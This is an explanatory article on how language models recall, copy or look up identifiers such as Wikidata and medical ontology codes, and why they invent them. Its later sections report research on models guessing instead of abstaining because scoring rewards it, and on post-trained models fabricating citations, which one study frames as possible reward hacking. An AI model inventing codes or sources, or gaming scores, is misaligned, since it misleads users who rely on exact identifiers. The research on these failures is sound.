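# Memory, copying and lookup: how language models produce names and identifiers

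## What are the ways a model can come up with a name?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. People often ask these models for a specific string, such as the name of a company, the code for a symptom in a medical vocabulary, a reference to a journal article, or a software package to install. These strings have to be exactly right, because changing one digit of a code makes it refer to something else or to nothing, whereas rewording a sentence usually keeps its meaning.

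A model can come up with a name or identifier in three ways. It can recall it from its weights, the numerical parameters set during training. It can copy it from text in front of it. Or it can write a description that an outside program uses to look up the name or identifier in a database, so the model never writes it. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, distinguished the first two. They called what a model learns in training "parametric knowledge" and what it is given in a passage when answering "contextual knowledge".

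### Predicting the next token

Models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Meta's Llama series write one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. The model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, based on the context and the text it has written so far. The software around it picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The context is all the text the model receives when answering, including the question, any instructions, and any documents or search results.

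A code usually takes several tokens, and its probability is the product of the separate steps:

P(t₁, t₂, t₃ | context) = P(t₁ | context) × P(t₂ | context, t₁) × P(t₃ | context, t₁, t₂)

Suppose a code is three tokens long, the right token has a probability of 0.8 at each step, and the software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. The whole code then comes out right about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and no step in this loop checks it against a register of real codes.

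Recall is a by-product of training. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens that came next in the training text more probable, so a name that often followed a certain phrase becomes likely after that phrase. In *From Memorization to Generalization*, Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) suggest that factual recall draws on these learned associations and on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent pieces of text, in which related meanings tend to lie close together. The distinction matters for codes because some have no meaning that an embedding could capture.

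### Entities, identifiers and SPARQL

An entity is anything one can make statements about, such as a person, a program, a disease or a place. A name is an unreliable way to pick out an entity, because several entities can share it. Wikidata has two items called "Elvis Presley", numbered Q303 for the singer and Q610926 for his self-titled album. Each number is an identifier, a string that picks out one thing in a registry. DOIs (the permanent codes of journal articles) and the names of software packages are also identifiers.

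Wikidata is a knowledge base, an external store of entities, their identifiers and facts about them. Volunteers edit it, and it holds over 120 million entities, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikidata API* page. Each item has an identifier that begins with Q, and each property, which is a relation between items, has one that begins with P. Each fact is a triple of a subject, a property and a value.

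Programs put questions to Wikidata in a query language called SPARQL. The simplest query, as Library Carpentry's *Introduction to querying* explains, is a triple in which a variable, marked by a question mark, replaces one of the three parts. The database then returns whatever fits the gap. For the question "Who developed Skype?" the query is:

```
SELECT ?developer WHERE { wd:Q40984 wdt:P178 ?developer . }
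```

Here Q40984 is Skype and P178 is the property "developer". The prefixes wd: and wdt: abbreviate longer web addresses. The words "Skype" and "developer" cannot replace the codes in a query of this form.

### One question by three routes

The Skype question comes from *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to illustrate an experiment on how much models rely on memorized codes. The simplest prompt in the experiment gives the model only the question and an instruction to translate it into a SPARQL query over Wikidata. This is a closed-book task, meaning the model has no documents, search results or other outside source.

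To write the query correctly, the model needs to know SPARQL's grammar, how Wikidata arranges this fact (with the product as subject and the developer as value), and both codes exactly. GPTKB, a knowledge base that researchers filled by asking a language model for facts, lists Microsoft and Skype Technologies as Skype's developers, so a model may well be able to name the companies in plain English. But it may still fail to write the query, because "Q40984" followed "Skype" in far fewer training texts than "Microsoft" did.

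A second version of the prompt adds two lines, which state that wd:Q40984 is Skype and that wdt:P178 is developer. The model can now copy the codes from a few lines above instead of recalling them, though it still has to get the grammar right and put each code in its proper slot. It still predicts one token at a time. Listing the codes makes their tokens far more probable, but the model could still produce a different code.

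The codes have to be found before the model can copy them. Gashkov and colleagues took them from the reference queries that came with their test questions, so the list was always complete and never contained a namesake. A system in everyday use has no reference query, so it has to run a search on the user's question and place the results in the prompt. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and a chatbot that searches the web before it answers does much the same. RAG can fail at either step. The search may miss the right entry or bring back three similar ones, and the model may write something other than what the search found. *Reducing Hallucinations in Language Model-based SPARQL Query Generation Using Post-Generation Memory Retrieval* (Sharma, Pal and Zouaq, 2025) gives the second weakness as the reason for trying another arrangement.

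In their arrangement the model writes the query with placeholders and then says in words what each placeholder means. For Skype the output would look roughly like this, in simplified notation:

```
SELECT ?developer WHERE { entity1 relation1 ?developer . }
entity1 = Skype (software for internet calls and messages)
relation1 = developer (organisation or person that developed the item)
```

A separate program then looks for "Skype" among the labels in its store. If it finds no match, or more than one, it turns the label and the description together into an embedding and picks the stored entry with the nearest embedding. It does the same for "developer", writes Q40984 and P178 into the query, and sends it. This search happens after the model writes, whereas RAG searches before. Sharma and colleagues argue that the later search is easier, because a label with a description resembles a stored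 entry more closely than a user's question does.

The model no longer needs to recall the digits or copy them from the prompt, but it does need to describe Skype well enough to distinguish it from anything with a similar name. If the description is poor, the program will still insert a real code, but it may be the code for something else.

### Opaque and lexicalized identifiers

How much a model must recall to produce an identifier depends on how the identifier's characters relate to what it stands for. In the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary for the signs and symptoms of disease, tremor is HP:0001337 and ataxia is HP:0001251. In the Gene Ontology, which describes what genes and their products do and where in the cell they act, the nucleus is GO:0005634. These identifiers are opaque, meaning that their characters don't indicate what they stand for. Gene symbols such as TP53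 (tumor protein p53) and SOD1 (superoxide dismutase 1) are lexicalized, meaning that a reader who knows the full name can nearly guess the symbol.

Registry designers deliberately choose identifiers that carry no meaning. A number isn't tied to any language, so Wikidata can attach labels in hundreds of languages to the same Q-number. The number can also stay the same when the accepted name of a disease changes.

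Pericharla and colleagues, who define lexicalization as a matter of degree, looked for signs of it inside a model. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, to compute embeddings for 200 pairs of term and identifier from each of three vocabularies. They then measured how similar each term was to its own identifier and to the identifiers of other terms. Protein names had an average similarity of 0.54 to their own gene symbols and 0.48 to the others, a small gap but far larger than chance would produce. There was no gap for the two vocabularies with opaque codes, such as HP:0001337 for "tremor".

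A correct answer therefore means different things in the two cases. A model that gives TP53 for "tumor protein p53" may have seen the pair in training, or may have built the symbol from the name. It can't build an opaque code this way, which is why Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) chose the vocabularies they used in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*. The Gene Ontology codes for "kidney development" and "kidney morphogenesis", for example, are GO:0001822 and GO:0060993, and neither number can be worked out from its label. A blind guess among the 42,854 concepts they tested would be right about once in 43,000 tries, so a model that answers correctly with any regularity must have stored the pairs. Most package names are near the lexicalized end of the scale, so they are easier to guess, but a wrong guess is also more likely.

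### Invented identifiers and wrong existing ones

When a model gets an identifier wrong, it writes either an invented identifier, which is well formed but appears in no registry, or a wrong existing identifier, which is a real entry for a different thing. For example, GO:0060219 stands for the differentiation of a type of light-sensing cell in the eye, but GO:0060519, which differs by one digit, stands for a process in the growth of the prostate.

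Many studies don't separate invented identifiers from real ones that belong to something else. Pericharla and colleagues, for example, mark an answer right if it matches the reference exactly and wrong otherwise, which is reasonable for measuring recall but doesn't show what kind of mistake the model made. Bombieri and colleagues separated the two by checking whether each wrong code existed. They gave four models the labels of concepts from the Gene Ontology, the anatomy vocabulary Uberon, the disease classification ICD-10 and Wikidata, and asked for the codes. The models were the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Pythia-12B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. Of GPT-4's wrong answers, invented codes made up 8% on the Gene Ontology, 15% on Wikidata, 16% on Uberon and 30% on ICD-10. The rest were real codes for other things. Invented codes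 made up more than half the errors in only one of the sixteen combinations of model and vocabulary, Pythia-12B on ICD-10.

These proportions depend partly on how full a registry is. Wikidata numbers its items in sequence and has passed a hundred million, so a Q-number picked at random from that range will usually belong to something. The Gene Ontology uses seven-digit codes for its roughly 43,000 concepts, so less than half a percent of the possible codes are in use. Those codes cluster in certain ranges, but GPT-4 is still very unlikely to have produced real ones more than nine times in ten by chance. It was more likely repeating codes from its training data and attaching them to the wrong labels. All four models also repeatedly gave the same wrong codes for different concepts, which supports this explanation.

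An invented identifier is fairly easy to catch, at least in principle. A program can check it against the registry, and even without that check, a query containing it will normally come back empty, which is a warning. A wrong identifier that exists is harder to catch, because it passes the registry check and a query containing it may run normally and return an answer.

Lookup can produce this error too. The question-answering system DeepPavlov searches for its codes instead of recalling them, and its raw output on a set of test questions contains several cases. DICE Research, a university data-science group, has put that output online. Asked where the president of Montenegro was born, the system used Q22686, the code for Donald Trump, and returned the New York hospital where he was born. Most readers would notice that. Asked which European Union countries had adopted the euro, it used the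 code for the European Geosciences Union and answered "Germany". Germany does use the euro, so the answer looks merely incomplete. The system gave this answer a confidence score of 7.5, compared with 2.1 for its correct answer that J. K. Rowling wrote Harry Potter.

Comparing the code's label with the words of the question would have caught the mistake about the geoscientists, but not the one about Michael Jackson. When asked for the date of his death, the system used the singer's code and gave the right date in June 2009. But it used the code of another Michael Jackson when asked how he died, and listed Parkinson's disease among the causes. That code's label also matches the name perfectly, so a reader would need the item's description or some knowledge of the singer to spot the mistake.

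### Why names make a good test

Despite these complications, identifiers are among the easier model outputs to mark. A short program can check thousands of codes for terms such as tremor against the Human Phenotype Ontology, whereas someone has to judge whether a summary or an explanation of a theorem is good, and judges differ. Ambiguous names are sometimes a problem. Several Wikidata items can carry the same label, so Bombieri and colleagues accepted any code whose label matched the one in their prompt. The code for either item labelled "Elvis Presley", for example, would have counted as correct.

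## Which identifiers do models remember?

When recent models recall medical codes, they still give more wrong codes than right ones. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 on SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary of more than 350,000 concepts with opaque numeric codes, such as 233604007 for pneumonia. Each model received a hospital discharge summary and a list of the medical phrases in it, and had to give the code for every phrase from memory. Opus 4.6 matched the answer key for 45% of the phrases, Sonnet 4.5 for 39% and GPT-5.2 for 30%.

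Between 14% and 19% of the codes the models gave are not in the edition of SNOMED CT that the test used. Most of the errors were therefore existing codes that were wrong, which made up about two thirds of Sonnet's errors, three quarters of Opus's and four fifths of GPT-5.2's. Those shares are probably too high because the answer key is debatable, though the count of nonexistent codes doesn't depend on the key. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells its own coding system, and that system supplied much of the key. A phrase can also have more than one defensible code. For "Creat" in a list of blood results, the original key had a general code for measuring creatinine, while the revised key had the code for measuring it in serum, so a model that gave the general code would be marked wrong.

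The phrases that led models to produce the most nonexistent codes were mostly abbreviations for routine blood measurements, such as MCV and RDW. Born and colleagues also estimated how common each concept is by running their system over 100,000 discharge summaries, and found almost no correlation (−0.04) between that estimate and the rate of nonexistent codes. This is surprising at first, since one would expect models to do worst on rare concepts.

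Recent models have much less trouble with facts in ordinary words. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna gave the right gender and age more than 97% of the time for public figures whose names they recognised. But a model can get a code wrong even when given its correct description. In one experiment in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026), a language model received the official descriptions of the right ICD-10 codes and had to write the codes. It scored only 44 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missing and wrong codes. Some errors were near misses, such as M54.50 where the answer key had M54.5.

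### Differences between vocabularies

The widest comparison of vocabularies is older. Bombieri and colleagues, whose four models all date from 2024 or earlier, gave each model a label and asked for nothing but the code. These are the shares of exactly right answers:

| Vocabulary | Pythia-12B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 24.9% | 37.5% |
| Gene Ontology | 0.7% | 1.4% | 6.1% | 12.7% |
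| Uberon | 0% | 0.03% | 0.35% | 1.3% |
| Wikidata | 0% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

ICD-10's lead comes partly from the design of the test. To save money, Bombieri and colleagues used only the shorter ICD-10 codes, about 11,500 out of 73,000, which stand for less specific diseases. ICD-10 codes also aren't fully opaque, since related diseases share their opening characters. For Wikidata they chose 30,000 items ranging from popular to obscure, and GPT-4 gave the right number for fewer than one in a hundred. It could therefore seldom write even a simple query like the one for Skype's developer unless something supplied the numbers.

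Most of GPT-4's errors were real codes for other things, so Bombieri and colleagues checked whether those things were related to the right answer. They compared the label of each wrong code with the correct label, dividing the number of words the two share by the number of distinct words across both. "Heart valve morphogenesis" and "heart trabecula morphogenesis", for example, share two words out of four and score 0.5. GPT-4's wrong answers on the Gene Ontology averaged 0.34, so many were codes for something with a similar name. Some of that overlap is due to chance, because Gene Ontology labels reuse stock phrases such as "regulation of". But Pythia-12B averaged only 0.15 on the same vocabulary, which suggests that GPT-4 often chose a term related to the right one. On the other three vocabularies no model averaged above 0.05, and the wrong codes mostly belonged to things with quite different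 names.

The models also gave the same codes for many different concepts. For the 42,854 Gene Ontology concepts, GPT-4 produced 12,308 different codes and Pythia-12B produced 1,353. In the three weaker models, but not in GPT-4, the codes repeated most often tended to be ones that are common on the web. These models may have defaulted to a common code when they had no better candidate.

### Exposure to the code

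Much of the difference in how well models remember codes seems to come from how often each code appeared in their training data. OpenAI and Google haven't published the training data of these models, so Bombieri and colleagues used the web as a stand-in. For each concept, they searched Google for pages containing both the exact label and the exact code. They excluded Uberon and Wikidata because the models got so few of those codes right. They sorted the concepts of the Gene Ontology and of ICD-10 into 50 groups each, from the rarest label-code pairs to the most common, and measured each model's accuracy in each group.

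Accuracy rose with the counts. For GPT-4, the rank correlation (1 means two lists are in exactly the same order) was 0.98 on the Gene Ontology and 0.92 on ICD-10. GPT-4 got every Gene Ontology code right in some of the most common groups. The counts also help explain the low scores on Wikidata, whose numbers seldom appear beside their labels on web pages.

Correlations this high hold for group averages, which even out chance differences between individual codes. For single codes, the correlation is much weaker. In *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024) asked GPT-4 for the codes of 18,800 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology and counted how often each code appears in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical articles. GPT-4 got 8% right, and the correlation between a code's count and a correct answer was 0.33. It got 57% of the 462 codes with the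 highest counts right, compared with 7% of the rest.

Do and colleagues also counted the terms themselves. On average, a phenotype term had a count of about 22,000 in the archive, and its code had a count of one. The term's own count had almost no relation to accuracy (0.03). A model can therefore be trained on many texts about tremor without learning HP:0001337, because it needs texts that contain both. This probably explains the odd result with SNOMED CT, since Born and colleagues counted how often a concept comes up in hospital notes, which is a poor guide to how often its number appears in print. They also looked only at nonexistent codes, which were a minority of the errors.

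Many codes rarely appear in print. Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, tested GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the whole Human Phenotype Ontology. The two models got about 9% of the codes right. For the 40% of terms that curators have never used to describe a disease, the success rate was 0.3%. The length of a term and its place in the hierarchy made little difference.

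Leaving unused terms out of a test therefore makes a model look better. GPT-4 got 33% right when Do and colleagues tested it on 1,839 Gene Ontology codes for parts of the cell. GPT-4o, a later model, got only 18% right when Hier and colleagues tested it on all 4,023 of these codes. More than half of the 4,023 had never been used by a curator for a protein.

Both models did better on phenotype codes that begin with three zeros, even after Hier and colleagues adjusted for how much each code is used. They suggest this is because the models' software splits the digits into predictable chunks. If "000" is one chunk, the model has less left to recall. Leading zeros made no such difference for Gene Ontology codes.

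All these counts are proxies for how often an identifier appears in a model's training data, and a search engine's page count is a rough one. Bombieri and colleagues could check their web counts for one model, Pythia-12B, because its training data included articles from PubMed, a biomedical literature database. Counts from PubMed alone correlated with the web counts (0.80) and with Pythia's accuracy (0.87).

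In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) looked up what their models had read instead of relying on proxies. They marked mentions of more than seven million entities in English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team", and trained small models of up to one billion parameters on that text. These models answered 7.4% of a set of factual questions correctly, but 66% of the questions whose subject and answer often appear together in the training text. The answers were names, which are easier than codes, but the pattern is the same. The models also learned facts better from passages that name the entity than from passages that only refer to it indirectly.

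### Stable answers as a sign of memory

A user can't see how often a code appeared in training, but can ask for it several times. Bombieri and colleagues tested whether the answer stays the same when it comes from memory. They used 1,000 concepts from each of the Gene Ontology and ICD-10, spread evenly over the popularity groups, and ran GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pythia-12B, leaving out GPT-4 because of the cost. In one test they put the same question in English, Italian, German, French and Spanish. In another they raised the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each token more random, in eleven steps from 0 to 1. They scored stability as

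stability = 1 − (U − 1) / (M − 1)

where M is the number of times they asked and U is the number of different codes that came back. Five languages and two different codes give 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

Popularity groups with more stable answers also tended to have more accurate ones. For GPT-3.5 on the Gene Ontology, the rank correlation between stability and accuracy was 0.95 across temperatures and 0.85 across languages. The weakest correlation was 0.54, for Gemini 1.5 Flash across languages on ICD-10. In the rarest group, GPT-3.5's codes changed from one attempt to the next and none was right. Asking the identical question ten times at temperature zero did not help separate right answers from wrong ones, because the models repeated both. These correlations again use group averages, so they don't show how far to trust a single stable answer.

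### Gene symbols and gene numbers

A second possible explanation for lexicalized identifiers is that the model works them out from the name. Genes allow a direct comparison, because each human gene has both a symbol and an opaque number. Tumor protein p53, for example, is both TP53 and HGNC:11998. In the fuller April 2026 version of their study, Pericharla and colleagues asked three models from 2024 for both. GPT-4o gave the correct symbol for 98.7% of the genes and the correct number for 8.5%. Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct symbol for 79.5% and the correct number for none.

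This gap fits lexicalization and exposure equally well, because the symbols appeared about 9,300 times on average in PubMed Central and the numbers appeared once on average. The two explanations make different predictions about rare or new symbols. If recall depends on exposure, a model should fail on these symbols, whatever their letters. Lexicalization predicts that the model will often succeed, because the name supplies most of the letters, and that training on some symbols will help with others.

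Do and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave 95% of gene symbols correctly, and that its accuracy had no correlation with how often a symbol appears in print. This only weakly favours lexicalization, because even the rarest groups of symbols had counts above 100, far more than a typical phenotype code, so GPT-4 may have seen all of them often enough to remember them. Models can also recall opaque codes fairly well with enough exposure. In the same study, GPT-4 recalled 46% of the accession numbers, which are opaque protein codes, for about 4,000 of the most heavily studied human proteins.

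Pericharla and colleagues repeated their embedding comparison with more pairs and added gene numbers. Gene names were again closer to their own symbols than to other symbols, but they were no closer to their own numbers than to other numbers. So a name and an identifier are not close just because they refer to the same gene.

Pericharla and colleagues call the difference modest and treat lexicalization as a contributing factor. Exposure could also produce the difference, since a model that often reads "TP53" next to "tumor protein p53" may learn to represent them similarly.

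### What fine-tuning can add

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. It can test the effect of exposure directly because the researcher decides which codes the model sees. Pericharla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 600 term-code pairs from each vocabulary. They wrote five versions of the question for each pair and trained on the full set 20 times, so the model saw each pair 100 times. They then tested it on those pairs and on 600 withheld pairs that were equally common in print.

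| Type of code | Trained pairs newly right | Withheld pairs newly right | Withheld pairs newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenotype codes | 20.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Gene Ontology codes | 42.8% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Gene numbers | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gene symbols | 19.5% | 8.2% | 4.3% |

The model learned a fair share of the phenotype and Gene Ontology codes it saw in training, and almost none of the others. This shows that seeing a particular code caused the model to recall it, which is stronger evidence than any web count. Earlier exposure also helped. The model saw every trained pair equally often, but the Gene Ontology codes it learned had an average count of 15 in PubMed Central, compared with 3 for the ones it failed to learn.

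The gene numbers fit this pattern less well. They are as opaque as the phenotype codes and appear in print as often on average, but the model learned only 1.2% of them. A few widely printed numbers account for most of that average, so the typical gene number may be rarer than the typical phenotype code, which could explain some of the difference.

It is still unclear how much fine-tuning can teach even a single model. An earlier version of the study by Pericharla and colleagues, with 200 training pairs per vocabulary, reported only minimal gains on phenotype codes. In *Reframing ontology fact acquisition during large language model fine-tuning*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) trained the same base model on 800 phenotype pairs with nearly identical settings, and it ended up getting 71.9% of them right. No obvious difference between the two set-ups explains the gap between 20.7% and 71.9%, so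 neither figure should be used as a general estimate of what fine-tuning achieves.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also asked what makes a code easy to learn. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question 50 times at a raised temperature and noted whether it ever gave the right code. The model learned a phenotype code after about 3 passes on average if it had given that code at least once, compared with about 11 if it never had. So fine-tuning was partly strengthening weak memories the model already had.

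The same seems to hold for the few withheld codes that improved. Of 378 withheld Gene Ontology codes that the model got wrong at the start, 22 became right at some point. At any given pass, a withheld code that had appeared in the 50 attempts was about 14 times as likely to become right as one that had not. With so few cases, the estimate is imprecise, and the true ratio could be anywhere from about 5 to 44.

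This makes the result for gene symbols harder to interpret. After fine-tuning, Llama got about half of the withheld symbols it had previously gotten wrong right, compared with about 1% or less for the opaque codes. Lexicalization predicts this, because the model could learn how symbols abbreviate names and apply that to new ones. But symbols are common in print, so fine-tuning may instead have brought out weak memories of the withheld ones. Testing the model on genes that were first named after its training ended would distinguish the two explanations, because it could not have memorized those symbols. For now, exposure is better supported, by both counts and experiments. Lexicalization plausibly contributes too, but only for identifiers like gene symbols.

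*Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised Llama 3 70B's score for exact ICD-10 codes on synthetic clinical notes from 0.18 to 0.70 out of 1. The test notes were new, but many of their codes may well have appeared in the training notes, so the gain doesn't necessarily mean that the model can produce codes it hasn't seen.

Fine-tuning can also damage what a model already remembers. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tracked the 44 Gene Ontology codes that Llama got right before fine-tuning, and it got 24 of them wrong at some point during training. Most of those 24 were not in the training set. Pericharla and colleagues recommend looking codes up for practical work and treat fine-tuning as a way to study how models learn arbitrary facts.

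### From code back to term

Models are worse at the reverse task of saying what a given code stands for. GPT-4o gave the correct code for 33.3% of Gene Ontology terms but the correct term for only 17.0% of codes. For the Human Phenotype Ontology, the figures were 8.8% and 0%. Accuracy fell even for gene symbols, from 98.7% to 89.8%.

Pericharla and colleagues suggest that the order of words in the training text is responsible. An article usually gives the term first and then its code, as in "ataxia (HP:0001251)", so a model learning to predict the next token gets practice only in going from term to code. Other researchers have found the same weakness with ordinary facts and named it the reversal curse. A model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer when the question starts from B.

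Word order can't be the whole explanation, though. Pericharla and colleagues also fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B in the reverse direction, on questions that run from code to term. These copies still got none of the phenotype terms right, and 5.8% of the Gene Ontology terms. The marking may have been harsher in this direction, because an answer had to match the official wording of the term exactly, so a correct synonym would have counted as an error. Codes that differ by only a digit or two may also be hard for a small model to tell apart when they are the only clue in the question.

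## Why does a model that does not know a name invent one?

The format of a code is much easier to learn than its digits. Every code in the Human Phenotype Ontology consists of "HP:" and seven digits, so a model learns the format from every one of these codes in its training data, but it learns the digits for tremor only from appearances of the code for tremor.

Suppose a user asks for a phenotype code, and the model is certain to start it correctly with "HP:000". For each of the four remaining digits, the model's most likely digit has a 40% chance of being right, provided the earlier digits are right. If the model writes its most likely digit each time, the whole code is right about 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴ = 0.0256). But the code always looks correct, because any four digits complete the format. In the training texts, another digit nearly always follows "HP:000", so once the model has started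 a code, it is very unlikely to stop and write "I don't know".

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title. All three sound like dissertations in his field, but none was correct.

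### Facts that appear only once

Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that a model that predicts text well will sometimes hallucinate even if all its training data is true.

Kalai and Vempala's proof depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability also occur, on average, with that probability in the kind of text it learned from. Calibration measures how well the model's output matches that kind of text, so a calibrated model isn't necessarily truthful.

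Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are the only mention of that person's birthday. A statistical result that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would give birthdays that the training data lacks. A calibrated model therefore has to give unseen birthdays about 20% of the time to match ordinary text. The training data doesn't show which unseen birthdays are true, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all the unseen birthdays the model gives will be false.

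The general result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and the share of facts seen once is the number of facts that appear exactly once in them, divided by n. The last two terms are usually tiny, because falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and training sets are huge.

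The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact of the relevant kind, that the training data contains no errors, and that there are many more possible falsehoods than facts. It also assumes that no pattern in the data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. This excludes arithmetic, for example, because a model can learn the rules. The model in the proof also generates text without receiving a question. *Innovation* (2026) notes another limit of the framework, which defines a fact as something the source of the training text contains. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks.

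Opaque codes fit these assumptions fairly well. Their digits follow almost no pattern, each term has millions of possible wrong codes, and many codes probably appear once or never in a model's training data. References to articles fit less well. Kalai and Vempala point out that even an article nobody cites usually appears on its writers' CVs and in several indexes, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. They suggest that models may invent them because they lack the capacity to store every real one. The bound therefore explains invented codes better than invented citations.

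Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They show that a model's error rate when answering is at least roughly twice its error rate when classifying answers as valid or invalid. If no pattern separates right birthdays from wrong ones, the model misclassifies them up to half the time, and its error rate when answering can approach 100%. For arbitrary facts, they again get a lower bound close to the share of facts seen once in training. They also show that a calibrated model can come close to that bound, so the argument doesn't imply a much higher error rate.

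A model can escape the bound by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. Such a program is badly calibrated in the sense of the proof, but this doesn't matter to someone who wants true answers. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been trained only to predict text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work for general readers, makes the same point. Post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant, can reduce calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes rewarded outputs more likely.

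### When guessing pays

The statistical argument doesn't explain why assistants still invent names, since post-training could teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use, most of which give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero. For example, guessing the phenotype code, with a 2.6% chance of being right, earns an average of 0.026 points.

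A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs k points and abstaining scores zero, the average score for a guess is

p − k(1 − p)

which is positive only if p > k/(1 + k). To make guessing pay only above a threshold t, the test should set the penalty at t/(1 − t). The table shows what a guess earns on average when the model has a 2.6% or an 80% chance of being right:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guessing pays above | Average score at 2.6% | Average score at 80% |
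|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.95 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.90 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.74 | −1.00 |

Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3. They propose stating the threshold in the instructions of widely used tests, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a version of the argument in *Nature* in April 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

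The arithmetic shows that guessing is the best strategy on such tests, but experiments are needed to tell whether the tests, or rewards like them, make models invent names. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. So rewards can reduce guessing, though this result doesn't prove that earlier rewards caused it.

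Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this more directly by putting 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, at different stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in post-trained ones. Asking for citations raised the rate in post-trained models but not in most base models, and the effect was 47.8 percentage points larger in the post-trained models. Asking for a longer answer didn't have the same effect. Naboulsi also trained a scoring model that used only the surface features of citations, without checking whether they existed. It scored the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time because they contained more citations.

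Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to invent a source was strongest, but it didn't. A simpler explanation also fits the results. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so they produce sources when users ask for them. Naboulsi's verdict on whether reward causes fake citations is "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training and then measures fabricated citations.

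### Falsehoods that models learn from themselves

Post-training can also teach a model specific falsehoods that it produced itself. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and reinforcement learning often rewards the whole text if the final answer is right. A model asked to name the highest mountain might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, take this back, and then answer "Mount Everest". Because the answer is right, training makes the entire text more likely, including the sentence about Arizona.

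Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, measured this effect in six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families. They trained the models on 3,609 questions from each of two datasets, one about stories and articles and one of general trivia. They extracted false statements from reasoning that had led to correct answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the falsehood as one option. They then compared how often the model chose the falsehood just before the relevant training step and at later points in training.

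After training on the falsehoods, the models chose them 4.83 percentage points more often, compared with a rise of 0.17 points for falsehoods they had produced on questions outside the training set. The effect was almost the same whether or not the model had retracted the false statement in its reasoning. It was strongest on hard questions, probably because the training method gives more weight to a correct answer when few attempts succeed. When the correct option was "None of the above", the models picked it 7.23 points less often after training on the falsehood. The falsehoods also persisted in the models' memory through a second round of training.

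An increase of about five points is modest, and choosing a falsehood from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. Atmakuru and Goyal found that the probability of generating the falsehoods in answer to the original questions also rose, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to multiple choice. They didn't test codes, but if the effect also occurs with codes, a model could learn a wrong code and repeat it consistently, which would make stable answers a less reliable sign of a correct memory.

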